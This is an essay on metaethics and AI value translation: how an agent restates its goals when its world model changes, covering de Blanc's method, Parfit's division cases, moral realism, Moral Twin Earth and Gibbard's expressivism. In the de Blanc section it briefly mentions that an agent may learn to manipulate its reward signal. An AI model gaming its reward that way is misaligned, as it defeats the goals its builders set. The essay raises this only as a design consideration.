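# Can a moral anti-realist call a translation of values mistaken? Gibbard, Blackburn and the realist standard

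## How values are translated when a world model changes

In computer science, an ontology, or world model, is the set of states or entities an agent uses to describe the world. The agent states its goals in the same terms. For example, an agent schooled in classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and might understand temperature as the movement of atoms. If that agent later comes to describe the world in quantum terms, it no longer has clearly defined atoms to refer to, and someone has to restate the goal. A value translation restates values from the old ontology in the terms of the new one. There is usually more than one way to do this.

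Whether one way of translating values can be correct and the others mistaken is a question for metaethics, the study of what value judgements are and what could make them right or wrong. Philosophers who believe in facts about value can say that a correct translation is one that matches those facts. Those who deny that value judgements represent such facts need a different answer.

### De Blanc's method

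The example of the physicist's thermostat comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the first formal treatment of the problem. De Blanc called the agent's predicament an ontological crisis because an agent cannot plan when its goal has no meaning in its current model. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* later illustrated the point with a robot built to collect spare change around a house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of coins and furniture with one based on particle physics. The program crashes because the robot's goal function requires a list of household objects and receives something else.

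One way to avoid this problem would be to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses to explain them. De Blanc rejected this approach because people who build agents want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc therefore worked with goals about the world, using a deliberately simple model. The world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensory signal that depends on the new state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have different hidden states but the same possible actions and signals.

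The agent's values take the form of a utility function U, which gives a number to every state of O₀. What the agent needs is a number for every state of O₁. De Blanc's proposal is to build a map φ that runs backwards, from the new states to the old ones, and then to apply U to the result. The new utility function is U∘φ, "U composed with φ". The map is stochastic: it may treat a new state as partly one old state and partly another, by giving each a probability. The value of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

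U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

If φ maps a new state to old state 2 with probability 0.6 and to old state 3 with probability 0.4, the new state's utility is 0.6 times the utility of old state 2 plus 0.4 times that of old state 3.

Everything now depends on φ, and de Blanc asked three things of it:

1. The structure of the two models should determine φ, and the labels on their states should make no difference.
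2. If the two models are isomorphic, that is, identical in structure, φ should be an isomorphism, matching each state with its exact counterpart.
3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

The second is trivial on its own, since nobody needs to translate between identical models, but it matters as the limiting case of the third. De Blanc justifies the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model.

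De Blanc made "nearly an isomorphism" measurable by adding a second map, from old states to new. He wrote it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He also borrowed from computer science the idea of bisimulation, in which each of two systems can simulate the other. Given a state of the new model and an action, there are two ways to predict the result. One is to use the new model directly. The other is to translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the result of the action there, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. The maps are better when the two predictions are closer. De Blanc applied the same test in the opposite direction, and also asked that the two models agree, under translation, about what the agent will sense.

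The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)) over the possible outcomes i. It is zero when the distributions match and grows without limit as Q's probability for an outcome that can happen under P approaches zero. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total divergence across all actions and signals.

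This criterion selects the map φ that best preserves prediction, and the agent then uses φ to translate its values. Because the criterion does not include U, two agents with the same pair of models and opposite values would get the same φ.

### From four places to five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

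No map can make four places behave exactly like five, because the old corridor takes three steps to cross and the new one takes four. De Blanc's program looked for the best compromise by hill-climbing: it started from random values and made small improvements until none was left to make. It reached several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves but that a quite different map may beat. De Blanc kept the best result of ten runs:

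| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | place 1 | 0 |
| 2 | place 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | place 2 (0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | place 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | place 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, but the translation is inexact for the places in between. If the agent steps right from the second of the five places, the new model puts it at the third. Translating to the old model, taking the step there and translating back puts it at the third with probability only 0.283, and at the fourth with probability 0.715. De Blanc remarked that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true at the two ends, but the middle place of the new corridor returns to itself with probability only 0.276.

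None of this affects the chosen goal, because U is 0 throughout the interior. If the agent had instead had the all-or-nothing goal of standing at the second place (a variation on de Blanc's example), the same map would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place an intermediate utility of 0.503.

De Blanc judged the program's answer by his own intuitions. Before running it, he said that "intuitively" the agent should go to the right end of the corridor. He allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor had turned out longer than expected. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him. Afterwards he noted that the computed utilities agreed with "our intuitions". So the algorithm ranks maps, and a person outside the algorithm decides whether the top-ranked map yields the right goal.

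In de Blanc's old corridor, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end, so an agent that wanted to be there had no need to ask which description it cared about. In the new corridor, the right end is the fifth place, and the place three steps from the left end is the fourth. The criterion strongly favours matching the old right end to the fifth place, because the agent sees "right end" there and not at the fourth. A map that identified the fourth place with the old right end would incur an infinite divergence. This choice depends on the agent's sensors, so if its owner had stationed it there to guard a door three steps from the left end, the criterion would still select the same map, and the owner would call the result wrong.

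De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. In an early forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature" when choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, given that it is not symmetric. A better measure would resolve the second complaint but not the first, since someone would still have to say what makes its output correct.

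### Preserving a value and valuing rightly

A "correct translation" of a value can mean that the new value preserves the old one, as a good translation of a sentence preserves its meaning, or that the new value is the right thing to value now that the agent knows what the world is like. People who write about the problem easily shift from one meaning to the other. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) defined the task as connecting goals to models so that a change of model does not change the goal's effect, which is purely a matter of preservation. A few pages later, the task is to match to the new model those old goals "that are still desirable", which is a different test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction for artificial agents, between the normative problem of deciding what their target should be and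 the epistemic problem of finding out what humans want.

Whether someone has translated their values faithfully is a separate question from whether those values are right. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo imagines an egoist who cares only about their own pleasure and then accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist's ontology then no longer includes the concept of "my one future self." Ngo suggests that a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about what happens to anyone who is partly the same person as them. Even if this is a perfect translation of egoism, a utilitarian can still object that the egoist values the wrong thing. If the egoist instead came to care about everyone, the utilitarian would consider that an improvement, even though it would be a bad translation of egoism.

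Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made mathematical progress on preservation in *Natural Latents*. They considered two agents whose models make the same predictions about what they observe but explain the observations by different hidden variables. They asked when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second uses, and found that the first agent's variable must meet two conditions. The separate parts of what the agents observe must be independent of one another given the variable's value, and each part alone must be enough to reveal that value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Widely separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, and once an observer knows it, the details of one portion reveal nothing more about another. An agent whose goal concerns such a quantity can expect to find it again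 in a new model, but the theorem does not address whether the agent should still care about it.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on a site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started, also uses heat to address that further question. It describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that there is no such thing as warmth and stop caring, or they could conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and care about those motions as they used to care about warmth. The article recommends the second response as the default, and explicitly presents this as a recommendation. Someone who has erased every feeling about warmth is coherent, and so is someone who has attached the feeling to particle motion, so the wish to become coherent does not by itself give a confused person a reason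 to choose either response over the other.

### A person who divides

The default has something definite to apply to in the case of heat, but often it does not. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, the researcher contrasted a car painted a slightly unfamiliar colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it is "really not clear what to do".

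The following invented case, including its numbers, shows exactly what is unclear. An agent values a certain person's survival. In its old model, survival is all or nothing, worth 1 if someone later is that person and 0 if nobody is. In the new model, a person is connected to someone later by psychological continuity, which comes in degrees from 0 to 1. A person can also divide, leaving two later people ("continuers") who are each psychologically continuous with the original. The agent must now value a division that leaves two continuers, each with continuity 0.9. Three translations seem plausible. Translation A adds up the continuity of all continuers. Translation M takes the highest continuity that any continuer has. Translation B counts a continuer's continuity only if there is no other continuer, and otherwise gives 0.

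| Outcome | A (sum) | M (highest) | B (unique continuer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No continuer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One continuer, continuity 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two continuers, continuity 0.9 each | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The old model could describe only the first two outcomes, and all three translations agree on those. They differ on the third, division, which is better than ordinary survival under A, slightly worse under M, and as bad as death under B. An agent choosing between division and certain intact survival for the person would choose division under A and intact survival under M or B. If the alternative to division were instead a coin toss between intact survival and death, worth 0.5 under all three translations, the agent would choose division under A or M and the coin toss under B.

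De Blanc's formula excludes A but cannot settle the matter. Under U∘φ, the value of the divided state is an average of the old values 1 and 0, so it equals whatever probability φ gives to "survives". A probability of 0.9 yields M and a probability of 0 yields B, but no probability yields A's value of 1.8. The formula can never make a new outcome better than the best old one or worse than the worst. Someone who thinks two lives are better than one will regard this as a limitation of averaging and no argument against A.

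Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discussed an operation, first imagined by David Wiggins, in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a new body. People have survived with half a brain destroyed, so it seems that the person would survive if one transplant succeeded and the other half perished. If both transplants succeed, Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" He granted that identity is one-one, so nobody can be identical with two different people, and concluded that identity is not what matters. He argued that treating division as death would "confuse nought with two", because the original person's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

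This is a strong argument against B, but it does not rule out A or M. If each relation contains all that matters, two might be worth twice as much as one, or the second might add nothing to the first. Parfit compared a man who fears division to one who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. The comparison may incline a reader towards A, but Parfit used it only to show that division is not death.

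It is also unclear what kind of mistake B would be. Parfit allowed two criticisms of an attitude, that it rests on a false belief or that it is inconsistent. An agent with B can know every fact in the new model, including that each continuer has continuity 0.9. It can also be consistent in the logician's sense, since B assigns one definite number to every outcome, while caring that there is exactly one continuer. Parfit would call that preference wildly inconsistent with the agent's other attitudes to survival, but the agent may reply that uniqueness was always part of what it meant by survival, and that the old model never gave it a reason to mention this. Appealing to the old utility function cannot refute this reply, because A, M and B all reproduce that function perfectly. One could appeal instead to what the old concern meant, but some philosophers hold that whether two people mean the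 same thing is partly a question about what they ought to think.

Wei Dai raised a bleaker possibility. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, so there may be no translation scheme principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. In that case, A, M and B would simply be three things an agent might do next, and none of them could be mistaken.

### Realism, anti-realism and expressivism

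Ngo proposed a spectrum from "moral realism", where people's values converge as their ontologies improve, to "anti-realism", where they diverge. The proposal depends on admitting only "reasonable" restatements, as Ngo acknowledged, because some restatement can always be found that diverges from the others. For instance, an agent could pretend to have the old ontology and act on the old values. The proposal also uses the two terms in an unusual sense, since philosophers ordinarily use "realism" for a claim about what exists rather than about whether people's values converge.

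The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes a moral realist, in that ordinary sense, as someone who holds that moral facts exist and are objective. It explains "objective" with the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everybody could be wrong about that. But it is worth a thousand dollars only because of what people think, and if everyone thought it worth more, it would be. The realist holds that facts about value are like the fact that the diamond is made of carbon, so if division is in fact no worse than ordinary survival, translation B is mistaken even if every agent adopts it.

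Anti-realists deny this in several ways. An error theorist thinks that moral judgements are claims about objective facts but are never true, so "A is the correct translation" is untrue, and so is the same claim about M or B. A non-objectivist accepts moral facts but thinks they are like the price of the diamond, so the correct translation depends in some way on people's attitudes. A non-cognitivist thinks that moral judgements are not attempts to report facts.

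Expressivism is the modern descendant of non-cognitivism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, it holds that ethical claims express states of mind other than belief, such as desires, approval or commitments, and that those states give the claims their meaning. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting that one has it. If "B is mistaken" meant "I disapprove of B", a person who said it and a person who denied it could both be describing themselves truthfully, and they would not be disagreeing. Expressivists hold that the first speaker rejects B and the second does not, and that their disagreement is this clash of attitudes.

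Such a view seems to leave no room for truth in ethics. The early non-cognitivists mostly accepted this, but many later expressivists do not, and they draw on deflationism about truth, the view that calling a claim true says no more than the claim itself. On this view, "it is true that division is not as bad as death" means the same as "division is not as bad as death". An expressivist is as entitled as anyone to assert the second sentence, and is therefore entitled to assert the first.

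An anti-realist can therefore use the word "true" easily, but "mistaken" may be harder to account for. A person who calls B mistaken usually means that its holder has got something wrong, not just that they themselves reject it. They can usually also wonder whether they have got something wrong in preferring A or M. A realist can explain that worry as the thought that one's preference may not match the facts. Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, who developed expressivism most fully, both maintained that an expressivist can have the worry too. Their accounts then have to explain what an agent would be worrying about if it knew everything in its new model, had a perfectly consistent set of values, and still asked whether it had translated survival correctly.

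## The realist standard: matching the facts about value

For a realist, division either is or is not better than ordinary survival, and such an agent is worried about which. A translation is correct if it ranks states of the new model, and gambles between them, in the same order as V, where V(s) is the value that state s in fact has. The old utility function U does not appear in this condition, but it does appear in de Blanc's formula, U∘φ. So a translation can meet all three of de Blanc's requirements and still be wrong because U was wrong.

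On this view, the facts about value hold "even when we see them incorrectly or not at all" (*Moral Realism*, 2014). Suppose M is right about division, but every agent accepts B and no evidence or argument would ever change their minds. Whenever they have to choose between division and a coin toss that leads to either intact survival or death, they choose the toss, and half of the people whose fate they settle this way die needlessly. The realist counts those deaths as the result of a mistake, even though nobody will ever discover it.

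A realist can say all this without knowing which translation is right. *Moral Realism* points out that realists disagree about moral questions as much as anyone else, and may think they are in a poor position to answer them. Williamson (2021) is more confident, and in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* defends the view that people often state mind-independent truths about value and know many of them.

One argument for such facts is that people debate their moral convictions vigorously, which would be strange if those convictions were like a dislike of broccoli, as Brogaard and Slote (2022) observe in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*. Williamson argues that because evaluative words combine freely with all the others, as in "Four good nurses helped", a theory of meaning has to cover them all together. The best-developed theories, he adds, do this by specifying when sentences are true. He concludes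 that talk about value should be treated like other talk unless someone gives a good reason not to.

Williamson grants that nothing in these theories requires the truth to be mind-independent, so an expressivist with a deflationary view of truth can accept much of this. The expressivist will resist the stronger premise that a sentence is true only if something makes it true, which appears in an argument for realism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*.

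### Facts that physics cannot change

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not any of the properties the sciences study. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would mean the same as "pleasure is pleasure", which nobody could doubt. But people can doubt that pleasure is good. As Brogaard and Slote explain, Moore concluded that goodness is simple and of its own kind, and that ethics is independent of the sciences. Philosophers call this view non-naturalism.

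If Moore was right, no discovery in physics or psychology can change what is good. If psychological continuity makes survival good, for example, it did so long before anyone's model of the world included continuity. But a discovery can still change which things an agent ought to call good, because Moore also held that two situations can differ in value only if they differ in some descriptive respect.

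Moore's view applies to the person who divides, though he did not write about ontology change. At most one of A, M and B matches V on division. The link between value and description does not help to find which one, if any, because all three translations give the same value to any two states that are descriptively alike. That leaves intuition, which Moore thought was how people come to know moral truths. The encyclopedia compares moral facts with mathematical ones, which nobody can observe through a microscope either. An agent that finds it absurd for a double success to be a failure would therefore have some evidence against B, though like other evidence it could mislead.

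De Blanc's intuition that his agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor concerned only how to preserve the agent's goal. Moore would have asked whether there is anything good about standing there. If V is 0 at all five places, the goal was already mistaken in the old corridor, and no map between the models can correct it.

According to Brogaard and Slote, non-naturalists treat the dependence of value on description as a brute fact, with no explanation of why it holds. This is a drawback because an agent could then have a complete and perfect new model and still be unable to work out V from it.

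### What a value word referred to all along

Naturalists also believe in facts about value, but they identify them with the kind of facts that the sciences study. Richard Boyd developed the best-known version in the 1980s from a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had proposed for names and for kinds of stuff. Brogaard and Slote imagine someone long ago introducing the word "water" for the drinkable liquid that fills wells, rivers and lakes. Later speakers took over the word, intending to refer to whatever earlier speakers had referred to. That liquid was H₂O, so people had been talking about H₂O for thousands of years before chemists discovered what water is made of.

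This gives Boyd a reply to Moore. A person can doubt that water is H₂O, but this doubt does not show that water and H₂O are different things. Similarly, a person can doubt that some natural property is goodness even if it is.

Boyd held that a value word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. When people lack these things they suffer, and over time they revise what they call good. Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, likewise held that facts about value can help explain what people believe and do.

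If Boyd is right, an improved theory can reveal what people valued all along. Translation then looks like a discovery, as it was with water. The person who divides is a harder case, and Boyd did not discuss it, so this application of his view is new. In nearly all the cases that shaped how people talk about survival, there was either one continuer, with continuity close to 1, or none. In those cases, the total continuity, the highest continuity and the continuity of a unique continuer were the same, so a record of when people called survival good cannot distinguish between them.

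A naturalist can instead ask why survival mattered to people. Perhaps they called it good because a survivor finishes projects and looks after children. One continuer can do that and a second adds little, which favours M. Or perhaps they called it good because a survivor goes on to enjoy life. Two continuers enjoy roughly twice as much, which favours A. Uniqueness plays no part in either explanation, so both count against B.

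These explanations already contain views about what makes survival valuable, so the theory of reference alone has not settled the matter. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo argue that we can't justify an ethical conclusion by arguing from a theory of what moral words refer to. Boyd's account may well describe what would make A or M correct, but the agent still has to do some ethics to find out which one is.

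The causal account does better than de Blanc's criterion when the agent's owner has stationed it in the corridor to guard a door. The door regulated the owner's choice of goal, so in the new corridor the goal refers to the fourth place, where the door is, and not the right end.

### Values that were bad to begin with

A translation can preserve what a value refers to and still be a bad way to value things. Suppose a society ranks people by noble blood and then learns genetics. It finds nothing special in anybody's blood, but it learns that its heralds had been tracking descent from a few families, which shows up in shared DNA. If the society now ranks people by that DNA, its translation preserves the reference of "noble". A follower of Moore can object that descent never made anyone more valuable. A naturalist can make the same objection if the society also has the word "good" and that word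 refers to the satisfaction of human needs, because "Noble people matter more" was then false all along.

The naturalist has more trouble if noble descent also regulated the society's use of "good". Dunaway (2021), in *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk*, discusses a similar character, the philosopher Matti Eklund's Bad Guy, who applies the word "ought" to acts such as stealing from the poor, and does them. Others say he does what he ought not to do. But if his "ought" refers to a different property from theirs, he can reply that they fail to do what they "ought" to do in his sense, and he is as correct as they are.

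Moore's followers face this problem too. They can say that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they need to explain why Bad Guy's word refers to the same thing as theirs, since otherwise he has made no false claim.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this possibility into an argument against Boyd. They modelled it on Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". When they say "water is not H₂O", they are not contradicting anyone on Earth, because their word refers to something else.

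In the 1992 version that Dunaway quotes, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, people and institutions. A consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their outcomes, describes the property that regulates these words on Earth. A deontological theory, on which some duties hold whatever the outcome, describes the property that regulates them on Moral Twin Earth. Boyd's causal account implies that the words refer to different properties on the two planets, so when an Earthling calls an act right and a Twin Earthling denies it, both may be speaking the truth. But Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree about what makes acts right, and conclude that the account is wrong about moral words.

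The argument carries over to translation. Suppose the property regulating "good" on Earth makes A correct, and the one on Moral Twin Earth makes M correct. A surgeon from each planet has to decide what to do for the same patient, who can either divide or survive intact. The Earth surgeon says division is better, and the other says it is worse. They cannot both act on their judgments, and they would hardly stop arguing if they learned that their words have different causal histories. If each is right in their own language, the patient's friends must choose one planet's language before they can ask which translation is correct.

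Some philosophers advise realists to accept this. On their view, described in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), the two communities do not really disagree, whatever our intuitions suggest. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to debunk them. *Moral Kombat* instead denies that disagreement depends on sameness of meaning. On that view the surgeons do disagree, but it may be that neither is mistaken.

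Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Horgan and Timmons left out part of Boyd's theory. Boyd thought a causal connection fixes reference only if it tends, over time, to make what people say about the property more accurate. If so, merely stating that different properties regulate the two vocabularies does not settle what the words refer to.

A naturalist might also propose that both words refer to whatever the two communities would agree on after ideal reflection. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) objects that many different moral views are internally coherent, and that reflection could lead to any of them from a suitable starting point. Building the right values into the definition of an ideal thinker would guarantee agreement, but the naturalist would then have to say which values are right, which the proposal was supposed to settle.

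### Reference magnets

Realists would do best to explain how both communities refer to the same property, so that one of them is wrong about it. Dunaway calls a word semantically stable if it keeps its reference when people use it differently. "Red" is not stable, because if everyone applied it to slightly more orange shades, it would refer to a slightly different colour. "Ought" seems more stable, since people who say that one ought to be selfish seem to say something false about obligation, not something true about another subject.

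One explanation, which Dunaway traces to David Lewis, is reference magnetism. Lewis proposed that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on which properties are metaphysically privileged, or "elite", because elite properties are easier to refer to. If a community's use of a word fits an ordinary property exactly and an elite property fairly well, the word refers to the elite one. So if obligation is elite, the consequentialists of Earth and the deontologists of Moral Twin Earth can both be referring to it, however different their theories. Bad Guy may be referring to it too, in which case he is wrong.

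In the case of division, this explanation would give the two surgeons a common subject, and at most one of them would be right about it. But Dunaway notes that the explanation assumes there are no other elite normative properties close by. A and M are a problem for it because the total amount of continuity and the highest amount are both simple quantities, and it is hard to see what would make one of them metaphysically privileged. If neither is, or if both are, magnetism does not single out either one.

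Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" without elite properties. He starts from a theory of interpretation on which a person's thoughts have the content that makes the person most reasonable, and adds assumptions about what it is reasonable to do. Dunaway considers the result extreme because a word's role in deciding what to do would then fix its reference, making every other fact about its use irrelevant. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, also criticises Williams's account, though in defence of realism.

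### How much an agent could know

Dunaway thinks that "ought" is only moderately stable. Imagine people who share our values but say that one "ought" to end a famine single-handedly, because they do not restrict the word to what a person can do. They use it to decide how to act, but it plausibly refers to whatever would be best, possible or not, and so not to obligation. From cases like this Dunaway constructs an Argument from Risk:

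1. "Ought" could have referred to something other than obligation.
2. If so, we could easily have been in a world where it did.
3. In that case, we could easily have had false beliefs about what we ought to do.
4. If we could easily have had such false beliefs, our actual beliefs about what we ought to do are not knowledge.

In Dunaway's example, Suzy correctly believes that she has no obligation to give away 25 per cent of her income. If the people around her had used "ought" for a more demanding property, her belief would have been about that property and would have been false, even though she reasoned in exactly the same way. Colour words do not pose this risk, because everyone knows that their reference depends on how people use them. But a sensible person does not revise their view of their obligations whenever others start to use "ought" differently, so they may not notice when its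 reference has changed.

A change in ontology could change which property a word like "good" refers to. Once people describe each other in terms of degrees of continuity, they will probably start to use "survival" and "good" in new ways. They may then be unable to tell whether they have discovered something about the old property or begun to talk about a new one.

Dunaway does not conclude from the argument that scepticism is true in general, because it threatens a belief only if a world with shifted reference is close to the actual one, and even then a belief with a wide enough margin for error can be knowledge. Suzy might not know that she ought to give exactly 10 per cent of her income, but know that she ought to give between 1 and 30 per cent. An agent might similarly know that division is worth more than 0.5 without knowing whether it is worth 0.9 or 1.8. That is enough to reject B and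 to choose division over the coin toss, but not to settle whether to prefer division to certain intact survival, which is where A and M disagree. Dunaway adds that people often deduce a broad belief from a precise one, and then know the broad one only if they know the precise one. An agent that rejected B only because it was convinced of M would therefore know that B is false only if it knew that M is true.

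### Error as misrepresentation

If realists can explain how everyone's value words refer to the same facts, they can offer one correct ranking of the outcomes for every agent, whatever it valued before. They can also explain error as misrepresentation. An agent that accepts B represents division as worthless, and if division is in fact worth something, the agent has made the same kind of mistake as someone whose map omits a bridge. Expressivists may also call B mistaken. According to Golub, in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, the most promising way to distinguish realists from expressivists is by how they explain the meaning of a sentence like "B is mistaken". Realists appeal to facts about value, or to a relation of representation between words and the world, and expressivists do not.

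This account of error assumes that creatures shaped by evolution can form beliefs that track facts about value, an assumption Sharon Street has challenged. The account may also be incomplete. Clarke-Doane argues in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew the facts that both communities' words describe could still ask which of those facts to act on.

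## Gibbard's factual-normative worlds and hyperplans, and what an ontology change does to them

Allan Gibbard built his theory of value judgements around questions like the one the visitor to Moral Twin Earth asks. On his view, asking whether division is better than ordinary survival is asking what to do, and people answer by accepting norms or making plans. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, observed that two people could agree on all the facts of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of anything or have made a logical error. An agent that accepts translation A and one that accepts translation M may differ in this way. Gibbard did not write about ontology change, so the examples involving A, M and B are applications of his theory rather than his own.

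### Worlds paired with norms

In the first version of the theory, *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), a person who calls an act rational expresses their acceptance of norms that permit it. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, notes that Gibbard found this too simple, mainly because value words also occur inside longer sentences. Someone who says "If the operation will divide Ana, she should have it" has not told Ana to do anything. But if they add that the operation will divide her, it follows that she should have it. For this to follow, "should" must mean the same in the conditional, where the speaker does not endorse the operation, as in the conclusion, where they do. Philosophers call the challenge of explaining this shared meaning the Frege–Geach problem.

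Gibbard's solution was to describe value judgements by what they rule out. A factual-normative world is a pair (w, n), where w is a way the world might be that settles every question of fact, and n is a system of norms that settles whether each act in each situation is forbidden or permitted. Every judgement either holds or fails in each such pair, and its content is the set of pairs it does not rule out.

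Suppose Ana can stay as she is and be certain to survive intact, or have an operation. In world w₁ the operation will leave two continuers, each with continuity 0.9. In w₂ it will leave only one, also with continuity 0.9. One system of norms requires her to choose by translation A, which adds up the continuity of all continuers, and another requires her to choose by translation M, which counts only the highest. Staying as she is has value 1 under both translations.

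| Judgement | w₁ with A | w₁ with M | w₂ with A | w₂ with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation will divide Ana | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| If it will divide her, she should have it | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| She should have it | holds | fails | fails | fails |

The first two judgements both hold only in the first pair, and the third holds there too. They therefore entail the third, because judgements entail a conclusion when it holds in every pair where they all hold. Judgements are inconsistent if there is no pair where they all hold. The first judgement depends on facts alone. The third depends on both facts and norms, as many ordinary judgements do, and a statement such as "Division is better than intact survival" depends on norms alone.

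Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this explains why such arguments are valid, but points out that nothing in the sets is distinctively expressivist. Someone could describe beliefs about causes in the same way, by pairing possible causal laws with possible non-causal facts, and still be a realist about causation. A realist about value could likewise use Gibbard's pairs and add that one system of norms is the true one. The theory is expressivist because of its account of accepting a norm. For Gibbard, this is a state that leads people to avow the norm in open discussion and to be guided by it in what they do and feel. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts the link with guidance, since he could believe that he is morally required to report his betting income for tax and have no motivation to do so.

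He also asked what is wrong with inconsistency if norms are neither true nor false. In 1990 Gibbard gave the practical answer that people need the benefits of discussing norms together, and others stop taking an inconsistent speaker seriously. Sinnott-Armstrong replied that people keep talking to bosses and friends whose views are inconsistent, and that there is still something wrong with those views.

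### From norms to plans

*Thinking How to Live* (2003) gave Gibbard a better answer, because it replaced the acceptance of norms with planning, a more familiar state of mind. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) summarised the later theory as holding that normative beliefs are states of planning, including planning what to believe, or restrictions on such states. To think that Darwin's theory is warranted on today's evidence but was not on Hume's is roughly to plan to believe it if one has today's evidence and not if one has Hume's.

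Plans must be consistent in a way that feelings need not be. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005, *Is Gibbard a Realist?*) give the example of a man courting Cunégonde. There is arguably nothing wrong with his having mixed feelings about it, but if he plans both to court her and not to, he has undone his own plan. They object, though, that a weak-willed person can judge that an act is the right thing to do without planning to do it.

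In the new version, a hyperplan replaces the complete system of norms. It covers "any occasion for choice one might conceivably be in" (quoted in Yalcin 2016, *Expressivism by force*). For each option available on such an occasion, a hyperplan either rejects the option or rejects rejecting it, which amounts to permitting it. It may permit several options. Formally, it is a function h that takes a set of options and returns the permitted ones. Nobody has a complete plan, so Gibbard represents a real person's state of mind by the set of all pairs (w, h) that fit their opinions so far. The set shrinks as they make up their mind.

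A hyperplan also covers what to do if one is somebody else. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why Gibbard understood this literally. Suppose Jeremy plans to take a drink if he is in a thirsty man's position, and Alice plans not to. If Jeremy's plan covered only Jeremy in that position, and Alice's only Alice, the plans would be compatible and the two would not disagree. Gibbard therefore counts everything about the man as part of the situation, including who he is. Jeremy and Alice are then planning for the same case, and no hyperplan fits both plans.

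This gives a straightforward account of the surgeons from Earth and Moral Twin Earth. One plans to divide the patient, and the other plans not to in the same case. They disagree whatever the causal history of their words, so Gibbard avoids the difficulty that Horgan and Timmons raised for Boyd. The sets show which sentences can be inferred from which, but Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, thinks an expressivist still has to say what disagreement is. Yalcin is content to say that two states of mind are inconsistent because their contents are. Gibbard wanted to explain the inconsistency of contents by the inconsistency of states of mind, and thought that the reverse explanation was not truly expressivist.

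### The content of "that translation is mistaken"

A translation gives every outcome a number, so in any choice it ranks some option highest. A hyperplan goes against a translation B if, in some possible choice, it forbids an option that B ranks highest. The sentence "B is mistaken" holds in every world-hyperplan pair whose hyperplan goes against B. Someone who accepts the sentence rules out every hyperplan that always permits acting by B.

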